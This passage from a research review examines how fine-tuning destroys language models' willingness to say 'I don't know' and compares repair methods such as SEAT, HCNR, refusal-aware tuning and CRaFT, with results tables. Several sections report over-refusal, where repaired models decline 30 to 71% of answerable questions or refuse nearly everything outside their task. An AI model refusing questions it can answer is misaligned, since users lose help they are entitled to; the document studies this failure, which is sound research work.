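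Liu and colleagues also trained probes on activations collected during the reasoning. By the end of the reasoning, most probes identified unanswerable problems with more than 80% accuracy. These probes may only be detecting doubts the model has already written down. Kamiński and colleagues avoided this problem by using activations from the end of the question, before the model writes anything. Their probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the same collection of matched problems that Liu and colleagues used. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this model abstained on only 21% of the unanswerable problems.

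This is the clearest evidence that a model can carry the relevant information and still answer. It doesn't show that reasoning training left that information undamaged, because neither team ran the same probe on the model's parent. The gap was also in the question, and a model may detect that differently from a gap in its own knowledge.

### An experiment that could decide

The test should start with one assistant and two fine-tuned copies, one trained on memorized contracts and the other on HotpotQA. The questions should come in pairs that differ only in the author's name, with one about a real author whose books the assistant can name and the other about an invented author with an equally ordinary name. The invented names shouldn't be random strings like "Kbyymf SA", because any classifier could spot them from the letters. A word-count classifier should score close to chance on the pairs.

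Researchers would then train a probe on the original assistant and apply it unchanged to both copies at every layer, using authors that weren't in the probe's training data. They would also train a new probe on each copy. If a copy's new probe also did much worse than the original probe did on the original assistant, that would be good evidence the copy had lost the distinction, at least in any form a simple classifier can use. If only the original probe failed, the copy would still have the distinction but represent it differently.

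Token confidence would be a poor substitute for the probes. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that SFT often changes confidence scores when answer quality hasn't changed. In some of the scientific models tested earlier, token confidence fell while the wording became more certain.

Even a successful probe would not show whether the model can use the signal. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) show how to test this. They found directions in a pretrained model's activations that indicate whether it recognizes the person or thing in a question. Pushing the chat version's activations along these directions made it refuse questions about things it knew, or invent facts about things it didn't. Chat training had apparently reused a mechanism from the pretrained model. If the same push made a fine-tuned copy abstain again, fine-tuning would have left the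 mechanism for abstaining intact and cut off only the signal that triggers it.

The relearning test also needs a control. Researchers could take a pretrained model that had never learned to abstain, train it on the same contracts, and then give it the same 60 steps of repair. If it learned to abstain as quickly and selectively as the assistant did, the assistant's fast recovery would be little evidence that it had kept what it learned about abstaining before the fine-tuning.

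Nobody appears to have run this whole experiment. When a question has a false premise or a mathematics problem is incomplete, the existing evidence suggests that the model still detects the flaw but stops saying so. It is unclear whether the same is true for facts the model never learned, especially after it has memorized similar ones.

### Why the answer affects the cost of repair

If the model still distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't, the company only has to train it to express that distinction in its answers again, and a small set of examples might be enough. If the distinction is gone, the company has to either teach the model again where its knowledge ends, using examples from the company's own field, or start over from the original weights.

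Cheang and colleagues trained models to refuse questions they had answered wrongly while keeping their correct answers. The models learned to refuse 82% of the wrongly answered questions when the wrong answers looked different internally from correct recall, but only 33% when the two overlapped.

Even a signal that survives can be hard to use. Kamiński and colleagues used their probes to trigger abstention automatically, without fine-tuning the model. On single questions, this worked better than leaving the model alone, but a one-line instruction to abstain worked better than the probes.

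## Can the loss be prevented during fine-tuning or repaired afterwards?

Researchers have almost entirely prevented the loss of abstention in small models, even when training them to memorize invented facts, the kind of training that removed abstention most completely. Repairing models after fine-tuning also restores much of their abstention, but the repaired models refuse many questions that have an answer. Simpler measures, such as a lower learning rate, protect a model's general abilities, but the studies that recommend them didn't test abstention.

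### Keeping the original replies for invented subjects

Shen and colleagues designed SEAT (sparse entity-aware tuning) for companies that have only their own fine-tuning data and the original model. It has three steps:

1. Freeze a random 80% of the model's weights, so that training can change only the other 20%.
2. Copy each training example and swap its subject for an invented one. A question about one contract becomes the same question about companies that don't appear in the data.
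3. Train on the real examples as usual, but add a penalty whenever the model's predictions on the copies differ from the original model's.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FT}} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{original}}(y\mid \tilde x)\,\|\,p_{\text{tuned}}(y\mid \tilde x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $\tilde x$ is a copy with an invented subject, $y$ is the reply, and $\gamma$, the weight of the penalty, is 1. The KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and grows as they move apart. Suppose the original model would decline a copied question 90% of the time. If the tuned model would decline it 80% of the time, the penalty is about 0.04. If it would decline only 10% of the time, the penalty is 1.76.

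The original assistant already declines questions about companies that don't exist, so nobody has to write "I don't know" answers for this method or work out what the model knows. In the earlier threshold illustration, every definite answer to an unfamiliar question made the model less likely to abstain. Here, each such example has a copy that counteracts this effect. The two questions differ only in their subject, so the model has to limit its new answers to the subjects it has learned.

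The table shows how often human judges accepted a reply as an abstention on the 187 questions about made-up things.

| | Llama, contracts | Llama, authors | Llama, news | Qwen, contracts | Qwen, authors | Qwen, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA | 0% | 13% | 0% | 5% | 15% | 6% |
| Replay | 81% | 49% | 65% | 64% | 73% | 78% |
| SEAT | 95% | 98% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

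The SEAT copies still learned the new facts, and their answers had a word overlap of at least 0.987 with the expected ones. The team also tried elastic weight consolidation, a standard method that penalizes changes to the weights most important for earlier behavior. It did about as badly as LoRA, even though the team measured importance on questions the original model had declined to answer.

The penalty and the frozen weights both contribute. When Llama was fine-tuned on the contracts, the penalty alone gave an abstention score of 0.630, freezing alone gave 0.806, and the two together gave 0.954. Freezing alone seems less dependable than that score suggests, since it barely helped Qwen in the first version of the study. It also seems weakest on questions that resemble the training data. When asked for the delivery address in a contract that wasn't in the training data, the copy with only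 frozen weights made up "34, Rue Pasteur, Brussels", while the SEAT copy replied that it had no information about the contract.

Once the penalty is in place, the choice of which weights to freeze matters little: freezing random weights and freezing those most important for abstention both scored about 0.95. Without the penalty, freezing the most important 80% raised the score to 0.905, but the team had measured importance on the same questions it used for the test.

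Most of the evidence suggests that SEAT doesn't just teach models to decline questions with strange names in them, which was a concern because its invented names are random. Models trained on the contracts were tested with questions about the invented authors, who have ordinary names, and vice versa. They abstained 91% to 96% of the time. The models also got 99.1% of easy factual questions right, and Llama's score on TriviaQA rose from 0.510 to 0.576, so there is no sign of general over-abstention.

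The hardest case for a company is a question about a customer who isn't in the training data but closely resembles customers who are. The team gives examples of good replies to such questions but doesn't report how often the model replies well. The team also tested only short factual questions, and a task such as summarizing reports may have no obvious subject to swap.

### Returning some weights to their earlier values

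Shi and colleagues, whose probes suggested that fine-tuned models keep their self-knowledge, try to repair only the weights that express it. Their method, Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration (HCNR), works on an already fine-tuned model without further training. It needs the model's original weights, 128 honesty examples and 128 examples from the fine-tuning task.

The first step is to measure how important each neuron is to honesty and to the task. A neuron's importance $s$ is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to its weights, so a high value means that small changes to the neuron affect the loss a lot. The method then ranks the neurons by

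$$r = s_{\text{honesty}}\,\log\frac{s_{\text{honesty}}}{s_{\text{task}}}$$

A neuron with an importance of 4 for honesty and 1 for the task gets $4\ln 4 \approx 5.5$. If its importance is 4 for both honesty and the task, it gets zero, because restoring it would probably damage performance on the task.

HCNR selects the top half of the neurons in each weight matrix, then keeps only those in the 40% of matrices where fine-tuning changed the selected neurons most. It restores these neurons, about 20% of the model, to their values before fine-tuning. The rest of the network has changed, so the restored neurons no longer fit it exactly. A final adjustment compensates by bringing each layer's output on the honesty examples closer to the original model's.

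The table compares HCNR with three methods that train the model on thousands of examples: refusal-aware tuning, DPO, and ORPO, which combines imitation and preference training in one loss. F1 and the difference in refusal rates are averages over the five honesty benchmarks described earlier.

| | F1, HotpotQA | Difference, HotpotQA | Task accuracy, HotpotQA | F1, MedMCQA | Difference, MedMCQA | Task accuracy, MedMCQA |
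|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 52.0% | 31.1 | 30.7% | 57.2% | 34.6 | 10.3% |
| Refusal-aware tuning | 70.6% | 33.4 | 27.1% | 67.0% | 23.7 | 9.6% |
| DPO | 71.5% | 37.4 | 29.0% | 67.6% | 29.6 | 9.5% |
| ORPO | 70.3% | 39.9 | 29.6% | 70.1% | 44.0 | 10.1% |
| HCNR | 72.8% | 42.6 | 30.3% | 73.0% | 46.2 | 10.3% |

HCNR has the best scores and barely reduces task accuracy. It took about four minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 9 to 43 for the other methods. But its lead over ORPO in the difference between refusal rates is only 2 to 3 points.

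The averages also hide a lot of over-refusal. If each benchmark has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the formula used earlier gives these refusal rates for the HotpotQA model:

| | Unanswerable, before | Unanswerable, after HCNR | Answerable, before | Answerable, after HCNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 50% | 89% | 26% | 71% |
| NEC | 24% | 82% | 10% | 46% |
| RefuNQ | 20% | 79% | 3% | 41% |
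| KUQ | 54% | 92% | 4% | 30% |

Some refusals on answerable questions may be justified, because a small model won't know every answer. Still, an assistant that declines 30 to 71% of answerable questions would frustrate most users. On FalseQA, the repair made the model worse at choosing what to refuse, since the difference fell from 23 points to 18.

The abstract says HCNR recovers "33.25% of the compromised honesty", which the paper doesn't define. The figure is probably the average relative improvement in F1 over the fine-tuned model. HCNR raised F1 by 40% after fine-tuning on HotpotQA (from 52.0 to 72.8) and by 28% after MedMCQA (from 57.2 to 73.0), an average of 34%. If the figure were the share of lost honesty recovered, the original model would need an impossible F1. How much of the original honesty came back is still unknown.

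The choice of neurons also mattered less than the method's name suggests. After fine-tuning on HotpotQA, restoring random neurons and then making the final adjustment gave a difference of 36.3 points, compared with 33.1 for restoring the carefully chosen neurons without the adjustment. After MedMCQA, the two were about equal.

### Replay can teach a model to refuse everything else

Replay mixes older material into the new training data. Shen and colleagues used questions the original model hadn't encountered, with abstentions as the example answers, a kind of data SEAT doesn't need. Replay kept 49 to 81% of abstentions. They reported over-abstention only for SEAT, so we don't know how many answerable questions the replay models refused.

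Shi and colleagues tested a similar method with a small share of "I don't know" examples. On FalseQA, the HotpotQA model's refusal rates for unanswerable and answerable questions differed by only 2 points. By the same estimate as before, it refused 99% of the unanswerable questions and 97% of the answerable ones, so its F1 of 67% does not show a recovery.

Yet its accuracy on HotpotQA was 29.2%, only slightly below the original fine-tuned model's. It had apparently learned to answer questions that looked like HotpotQA and refuse the rest. A company that tested such a model on its own task and on unanswerable questions would see good results on both. It would notice the problem only by asking ordinary questions from outside the task.

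### Overruling the model from outside

Another option is to leave the fine-tuned model unchanged and replace some of its answers. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model for images and text, to answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. A probe then used the scores the model gave to every possible first token to estimate whether the question was answerable. If the estimate fell below a threshold, the system replaced the model's answer with "none of the above", which was always one of the options.

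The threshold was chosen on a separate set of questions, where it could block at most a fixed share of the right answers. The table shows the results on the test set, which had 5,626 answerable questions.

| | Correct abstentions | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model alone | 55% | – |
| Block, no losses allowed | 62% | 0 |
| Block, up to 0.5% losses | 74% | 8 |
| Training on abstentions | 87% | 140 |
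| Block, probe's default threshold | 92% | 298 |

The three blocking systems use the same probe and differ only in the threshold, so a company can adjust the threshold without retraining, based on how many right answers it is willing to lose. Training the model on abstentions caught more unanswerable questions than the careful thresholds and also corrected 33 wrong answers, which blocking can't do. On a fresh set of images, the trained model abstained correctly about 71% of the time and lost 4 right answers out of 912 questions, while the block with the 0.5% limit abstained correctly 66% of the time and lost none.

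This is direct evidence that a fine-tuned model's outputs can still contain a usable signal after it has learned to answer. But the questions were multiple-choice, and many were unanswerable because the right option was missing or the picture didn't match. Blocking may work less well on open questions about facts the model never learned.

### Training only on what the model knows

A company can also change the training answers so that they don't teach guessing. *Stick to What You Know* did this by keeping only the claims that the pretrained model could recall. To test each claim, another model wrote five questions about it, and the pretrained model answered each question twice. The claim stayed if at least two questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. About 79% of the factual claims passed.

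The study compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning and with training on the pretrained model's own answers. Each cell in the table gives the share of unanswerable questions the model refused, then the share of answerable questions it refused, which we can calculate from the published precision and recall.

| Training answers | FalseQA | NEC | RefuNQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57%, 12% | 44%, 12% | 51%, 24% |
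| Only claims the model can recall | 64%, 23% | 66%, 27% | 79%, 47% |
| Model's own answers | 56%, 12% | 44%, 13% | 53%, 25% |

Removing unfamiliar claims made the model abstain more on all three benchmarks, but it also refused about twice as many answerable questions. It became better at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions on NEC and RefuNQ, and slightly worse on FalseQA. In an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

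This approach suits a company that wants a certain tone or format. It can't teach the model a new product range, because it removes from the training data the facts the model doesn't know. The experiment also started from a pretrained model, so it is only indirect evidence about whether the approach preserves an assistant's existing willingness to say "I don't know".

Training the model on its own answers had almost no effect on how often it abstained, and keeping only the claims that Wikipedia supported didn't raise abstention either. But a pretrained model probably abstains rarely, so its own answers contain few abstentions to learn from. An assistant's replies to questions it can't answer would contain more, and SEAT in effect trains on such replies.

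### Restraining confidence on familiar examples

A drawback of training only on familiar facts is that they can make a model overconfident, as Wang and colleagues found. Their remedy, CogCalib, keeps the familiar examples but limits how much confidence the model gains from them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + I\,\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cal}}, \qquad I = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } -\ln p(\text{answer}) \le t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

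$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cal}}$ discourages extreme confidence, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cal}}$. The method treats an example as known if the model already gives its answer a high probability. With a threshold $t$ of 0.5, an answer with 90% probability has a loss of 0.11 and counts as known, while one with 20% probability has a loss of 1.61 and counts as unknown.

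One choice for the extra term is label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than complete certainty. If it spreads 10% of the target evenly over four options, the target for the right answer is 92.5% instead of 100%, so the model gains nothing by raising its confidence above 92.5%.

A fixed threshold would soon be out of date because the model keeps learning. The team therefore regularly checks which questions in a separate set the model gets right, and picks the threshold that best separates those from the ones it gets wrong. Before setting the first threshold, the team briefly trains the model on the answer format, since an unfamiliar format can raise the loss even when the model knows the fact. The method sorted known from unknown examples with about 99% accuracy on multiple-choice questions and 84% on open ones.

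CogCalib reduced Llama3-8B's ECE by an average of 57% relative to ordinary fine-tuning, which would lower an ECE of 0.20 to about 0.09. It maintained accuracy and also improved calibration on subjects outside the training data. On multiple-choice questions, it reduced ECE by 65% relative to ordinary fine-tuning and by 56% relative to adjusting the temperature after fine-tuning.

These results concern calibration only. CogCalib doesn't train a model to say "I don't know", and it treats unknown examples, the ones most likely to teach the model to guess, as ordinary fine-tuning does. It could still help alongside a threshold for abstaining, but Wang and colleagues' main tests measure accuracy and ECE, so they don't show whether such a threshold would catch more wrong answers.

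### Measures tested only on general ability

The simplest measure is to lower the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this greatly reduced the damage to general abilities while keeping comparable results in the target domain. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026), which trained a Qwen model to use software tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered its score on the new task by 1 point but preserved 9 more points of general ability.

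The trade-off was less favorable on questions from the US bar exam. When Joshi and colleagues allowed general ability to fall by no more than 3 points, ordinary fine-tuning could raise the exam score by only 7. The best setting overall gained 23 points but lost 10 in general ability. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, add that a lower learning rate needs proportionally more training steps to learn the same material.

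A low learning rate probably would not be enough to protect abstention. Shen and colleagues used a rate of 0.00001 for full fine-tuning, and abstention still fell to zero. Marek and colleagues call that rate small in one of their own experiments, but the comparison is rough because the right rate depends on the model and the length of training.

LoRA seems to be poor protection even for general abilities. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, a Qwen3-4B model learned Galician, and its average score on four general tests changed as follows:

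| *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) | Change in general ability | Wins or ties against the original in Galician |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | −14.3 points | 89.0% |
| Full fine-tuning, small learning rate | −0.7 points | 77.5% |
| LoRA | −13.4 points | 90.5% |

Lin and colleagues also propose token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), which gives less weight to tokens the model finds hard to predict. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) describes the weight of a token with loss $\ell$ as proportional to $e^{-\ell/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a typical loss in the current batch. If $\tau$ is 1, a token with a loss of 0.1 counts about 18 times as much as one with a loss of 3. TALR had the best balance of the methods Lin and colleagues tried, though none avoided the trade-off completely. Hard tokens often carry facts the model doesn't know, so TALR might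 also make the model learn less guessing from them, but this is untested.

In their tests of general ability, Joshi and colleagues measured whether models refuse harmful requests, but not whether they admit ignorance. They also found that most of the damage appeared when the model had to write a reply, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. A company that checks its model only with multiple-choice tests could therefore miss that it has become less willing to say "I don't know". *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) checks earlier abilities on five benchmarks. Four are multiple-choice, and none tests abstention.

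Training on the model's own outputs looks more promising in Joshi and colleagues' tests than it did in *Stick to What You Know*. In one method, the model writes its own answer to a training question. A slowly updated copy of the model, which is also given the example answer, then computes probabilities for each next token, and training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. When the loss of general ability was limited to 3 points, this method gained 18.5 points on the bar exam, compared with 7.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. On the science and tool-use tasks, though, ordinary fine-tuning with well-chosen settings did about as well.

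*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* used a related method to protect known facts. It trained a model for one pass on familiar questions, froze a copy, and then penalized the model when its predictions departed from the copy's. This reduced the loss of accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts. Updating only the attention weights also protected the known facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. However, the frozen copy had already been trained for one pass to answer every question, so staying close to it might not preserve the assistant's original willingness to abstain.

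Marek and colleagues avoided that problem by using the original assistant as the reference. They had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generate text from only the start-of-text marker, then penalized changes in its predictions on that text while training it on a hardware design language. This almost eliminated the loss on general knowledge and science tests. But the samples looked like pretraining documents, with openings about clinical trials or the tale of Cinderella. They probably contained few replies in which an assistant says it doesn't know. To protect abstention, a company could sample the assistant's replies to questions it can't answer and apply the same penalty to those.

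## Does training on "I don't know" examples work?

The most direct way to teach a model to abstain is to put abstentions in its training data. Kang and colleagues showed that these abstentions have to be on questions the model can't answer, so the developer first has to find out which questions those are. Refusal-aware tuning does this by testing the model on candidate questions. It makes models abstain more, often on questions unlike those in the training data, but they also stop answering many questions they used to get right.

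### The procedure

A developer asks the model every question in a training set and compares its replies with the correct answers. The developer then replaces the answer to each question the model got wrong with "I don't know", leaves the other answers unchanged, and fine-tunes the model on the edited set in the ordinary way.

The questions and answers below come from *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), the paper that named the method. The counts out of ten are made up.

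| Question | Correct answer | Model's first answer | Right in ten tries | New training answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is Lion Air headquartered? | Jakarta | Jakarta | 10 | Jakarta |
| What is the native language of Joseph Conombo? | French | French | 7 | French |
| What field does Lee Alvin DuBridge work in? | Physics | Music | 3 | I don't know |
| Where did Hippolyte Le Bas die? | Paris | Lyon | 1 | I don't know |
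| Where was Blaine Willenborg born? | Miami | New York | 0 | I don't know |

If we judge by the model's first answer, two of the five questions keep their answers. Other teams sample ten replies to each question and set a threshold for how many must be right. In one version, Yang, Chern and colleagues (*Alignment for Honesty*, 2023) count a question as known if at least one of the ten is right, which would keep four answers here. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, 2024) require all ten to be right, which would keep only the Jakarta answer. They found that a higher threshold made the model decline more often, as we would expect if its abstention rate moves towards the share of abstentions in the training data.

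The labels are also specific to the model whose answers they are based on. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on labels based on its own answers, it declined to answer 43% of the test questions it knew. With labels based on the answers of Baichuan2, another company's model, it declined 81%. Part of that increase probably came from Baichuan2's labels containing more refusals.

Relabelling discards correct answers that the model could have learned, so Zhang and colleagues preferred to keep every answer and add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. But the model still trains on facts it doesn't know, which Gekhman and colleagues later found harmful.

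### What the early experiments found

Zhang and colleagues also tested plain relabelling. The table shows their results for LLaMA-13B, a 2023 pretrained model, on simple factual questions from ParaRel. The shares of all questions are calculated from the published accuracy and answer rates.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects in training, ordinary fine-tuning | 67% | 33% | 0% |
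| Subjects in training, relabelling | 38% | 6% | 56% |
| Other subjects, ordinary fine-tuning | 42% | 58% | 0% |
| Other subjects, relabelling | 23% | 7% | 70% |

Relabelling removed over 80% of the wrong answers, even on subjects outside the training data, but it also removed over 40% of the right ones. Before any fine-tuning, the model answered 42% of the questions on the training subjects correctly, and after relabelling it attempted 44%. It had learned to attempt roughly the questions it could already answer, whereas ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 67%.

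The team also reported that models trained on relabelled data declined 98 to 100% of unanswerable questions from FalseQA, NEC and SelfAware, but the team included no answerable questions for comparison. In another test, OpenLLaMA-3B was trained on relabelled data from half of the MMLU subjects. It then attempted only 2.4% of questions on the other half and got about a quarter of those right, no better than guessing among four options.

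Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-chat, which had already been trained as an assistant, on 8,000 questions from TriviaQA. They tried two ways of making the labels more gradual than "known" or "unknown". One adds a phrase to each known answer saying how confident the model should be. The other uses all ten sampled replies to each question as training examples and replaces only the wrong ones with "I don't know", so a question the model gets right seven times out of ten contributes seven answers and three abstentions.

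In the table, "missed" questions are those the assistant didn't get right before or after training, and "known" questions are those it got right before training. Each cell gives the share it declined to answer.

| | TriviaQA, missed | TriviaQA, known | Search questions, missed | Search questions, known | New science papers, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 34% | 13% | 20% | 5% | 29% |
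| Relabelling | 48% | 10% | 31% | 10% | 34% |
| With confidence phrases | 59% | 11% | 51% | 14% | 80% |
| With all ten replies | 68% | 16% | 65% | 24% | 86% |

The last column covers scientific papers published in 2023, which couldn't have been in the model's training data. Plain relabelling barely improved on a prompt there, while both graded versions did far better. This suggests that a yes-or-no label discards much of the information in the ten replies. The graded versions also scored almost the same as the original assistant for helpfulness on requests such as summaries and creative writing.

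Cheng and colleagues used the strictest threshold for counting a question as known and saw the most over-abstention. Their model declined 84% of the TriviaQA questions it didn't know, but also the 43% of known ones mentioned above. Further training with DPO raised the share of all questions it answered correctly from 29% to 39%, but lowered the share of unknown questions it declined to 70%. The model also abstained on other question sets. After SFT alone, it declined 72% of unknown questions from Google searches and 98% of questions about made-up entities, although prompting alone reached 92% on the latter.

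### Why models decline questions they can answer

In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025) try to explain over-abstention. (This is not the Zhu who measured calibration during instruction tuning.) They cite Cheng and colleagues' results as a fall in accuracy from 45% to 29%. The loss was probably larger, because the 45% counts only questions that the original model got right in all ten attempts. In Zhu and colleagues' own test, Llama-2-7B-chat got 54% of TriviaQA right.

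They blame two kinds of conflict in the training data. The first is between similar questions with opposite labels. For example, a model correctly answers "Chicago" when asked which city has Chicago O'Hare International Airport. It gives the same answer for Chicago Rockford International Airport, which is in Rockford. The training data keeps the answer to the first question and changes the answer to the second to "I don't know", even though the model represents the two questions almost identically. The model may then learn to decline both.

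The other conflict develops during training. A model asked how many Scottish league teams have names ending in "United" might first say one, so the label becomes "I don't know". Later in training it might have given the correct answer, three, but the label still trains it to abstain. To see how common this is, the team briefly fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered correctly and confidently. The probability of the right option rose on 69% of the MMLU questions where it had started below 50%, though many of these rises may have been too small to change the answer.

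Their remedy, CRaFT, uses this trial run to filter the data. It drops questions the model got wrong if its answers improved during the trial. From the rest, it keeps the right answers the model was most certain of and replaces the wrong ones it was least certain of with "I don't know". For open questions, certainty is the average similarity in meaning between ten sampled replies.

The table gives right and wrong answers for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the rest are abstentions. The team trained separate models on MMLU and TriviaQA, then tested the MMLU model on ARC, a set of science questions, and the TriviaQA model on Natural Questions.

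| Right / wrong | MMLU | ARC | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67% / 33% | 81% / 20% | 67% / 33% | 40% / 60% |
| Original, told it may decline | 50% / 17% | 65% / 14% | 54% / 21% | 31% / 39% |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 70% / 31% | 80% / 20% | 55% / 38% | 21% / 49% |
| Relabelling | 64% / 22% | 79% / 16% | 45% / 13% | 17% / 26% |
| CRaFT | 53% / 10% | 74% / 13% | 44% / 11% | 19% / 28% |

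CRaFT beats relabelling in all four columns on the team's combined score:

$$\text{score} = P_{\text{right}} - P_{\text{wrong}}\,\frac{P^{0}_{\text{right}}}{P^{0}_{\text{wrong}}}$$

where $P^0$ refers to the original model. A model that declined at random would score zero, because its right and wrong answers would fall in proportion. On MMLU, each wrong answer cancels out about two right ones.

CRaFT is meant to reduce over-abstention, but models trained with it still decline to answer often. The abstention rate on MMLU was 37%, compared with 15% after plain relabelling. Across the two models tested, CRaFT produced fewer right answers than relabelling in seven of eight comparisons. It was selective about which answers it withheld, so it might suit a company that worries mainly about wrong answers, but it wouldn't suit one whose users complain about too many refusals.

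The team's data may also have encouraged refusals directly, since both methods trained on four "I don't know" examples for every ordinary answer.

In the last column, the habit of declining seems to transfer more reliably than the ability to choose which questions to decline. On Natural Questions, relabelling cut right and wrong answers by almost the same proportion, as declining at random would. Fine-tuning on answers alone gave an even worse ratio of right to wrong answers, so some selectivity may be offsetting damage from the training itself. Llama-2-7B-chat did better, with its ratio rising from 0.41 to 0.59.

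### Labels from inside the model

*Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) points out that whether an answer is right is a noisy sign of what a model knows, because a lucky guess counts as knowledge and a badly formatted answer counts as ignorance. Their method, GeoDe, uses a probe to choose the labels instead.

They first train the probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict from the model's activations whether it will answer correctly. The probe draws a boundary between known and unknown questions, and the distance of an activation $x$ from that boundary is

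$$d(x) = \frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -5$. A question whose activation is (3, 4) would be 4 units from the boundary, and one whose activation is (1, 1) would be 0.4 units from it. GeoDe keeps the quarter of the remaining questions that lie farthest from the boundary. It leaves the answers to questions on the known side unchanged and replaces the answers to those on the unknown side with "I don't know".

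An and colleagues score a model by combining an F1 for answering with an F1 for abstaining. GeoDe beat plain relabelling by 0.5 to 5.3 points across two models and four question sets when it used activations from the end of the question. On Natural Questions, Llama-3-8B's F1 for answering rose from 47.0 to 54.0 while its F1 for abstaining stayed at about 78. The training seems to have reduced over-abstention without making the model guess more.

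Outside the training data, however, prompting still compares well with fine-tuning. On Natural Questions, telling Llama to abstain when uncertain matched plain relabelling on the combined score (58.7 for both), and for Qwen3-8B the prompt did slightly better. GeoDe beat the prompt by 5.3 points on Llama and 1.8 points on Qwen3-8B.

### A token that means "I don't know"

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, avoid question-and-answer labels altogether. They add a new token, IDK, to the model's vocabulary and continue pretraining on ordinary text. Whenever the model's favorite next token is wrong, part of the training target moves to IDK:

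$$\text{target} = (1-\lambda)\,y_{\text{correct}} + \lambda\,y_{\text{IDK}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac12\left(1-\frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\text{max}}}\right)$$

Suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of" and the model gives "Germany" 50% and "France" 20%. Then $\lambda$ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2/0.5) = 0.3, so the target is 70% "France" and 30% IDK. The factor of 0.5 keeps IDK's share of the target from exceeding the correct word's. When the model's most likely token is correct, $\lambda$ is zero and an extra penalty pushes down the probability of IDK.

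The team trained Mistral-7B this way on a billion tokens. On TriviaQA questions rewritten as sentences to complete, right answers stayed at 52% and wrong ones fell from 48% to about 20%. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, wrong answers fell from 65% to 6%, but right ones also fell from 36% to 21%, a bigger drop than the "small loss" of knowledge the team describes. Sampling several answers and abstaining unless more than half agreed gave slightly more of both, 24% right and 9% wrong, but required generating every answer several times. The token also needs a reasonably capable model, since the share of right answers collapsed in models with 70 and 160 million parameters.

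Cohen and colleagues suggest that a developer could fine-tune the model after it has learned to express uncertainty. Ordinary fine-tuning might undo this learning, since the developer's example answers would never contain IDK.

### DeclineCraft and the trade-off

Many company assistants retrieve documents before they answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know? (2025)* adapts refusal-aware tuning to these systems by including retrieved documents in the training prompts and basing the labels on what the model knows with retrieval. A newer benchmark tests the effects of other kinds of abstention training in this setting.

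*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests models with questions about the game Minecraft, written using dated pages from its wiki. The models could search only pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. The 700 answerable questions rely on those pages, while the 300 unanswerable ones concern things added later, such as copper horse armor. A model passes an unanswerable question only if it responds that it lacks the information. Qwen3 32B's reply that copper horse armor was "not a recognized item in the game" counted as a failure because the model had no way to verify that.

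Retrieving five passages raised the average rate of correct abstention from 17% to 56% across 40 combinations of model and thinking setting. Letting the models search again lowered it to 46%, with almost no gain in accuracy. Neither larger nor newer models were significantly better at abstaining.

The team also tested three models that other researchers had trained to abstain. The two Trust-Align models learned through preference training to answer only from retrieved documents. Abstain-R1 learned to abstain through rewards. The table compares them with the Qwen2.5 assistants they came from. Attempt rates marked "about" are calculated from the published accuracy figures. "Difference" is again the gap in abstention between unanswerable and answerable questions.

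| | Correct abstention | Answerable questions attempted | Difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 33 points | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 33 points | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 53 points | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 32 points | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 75.9% | 52 points | – |
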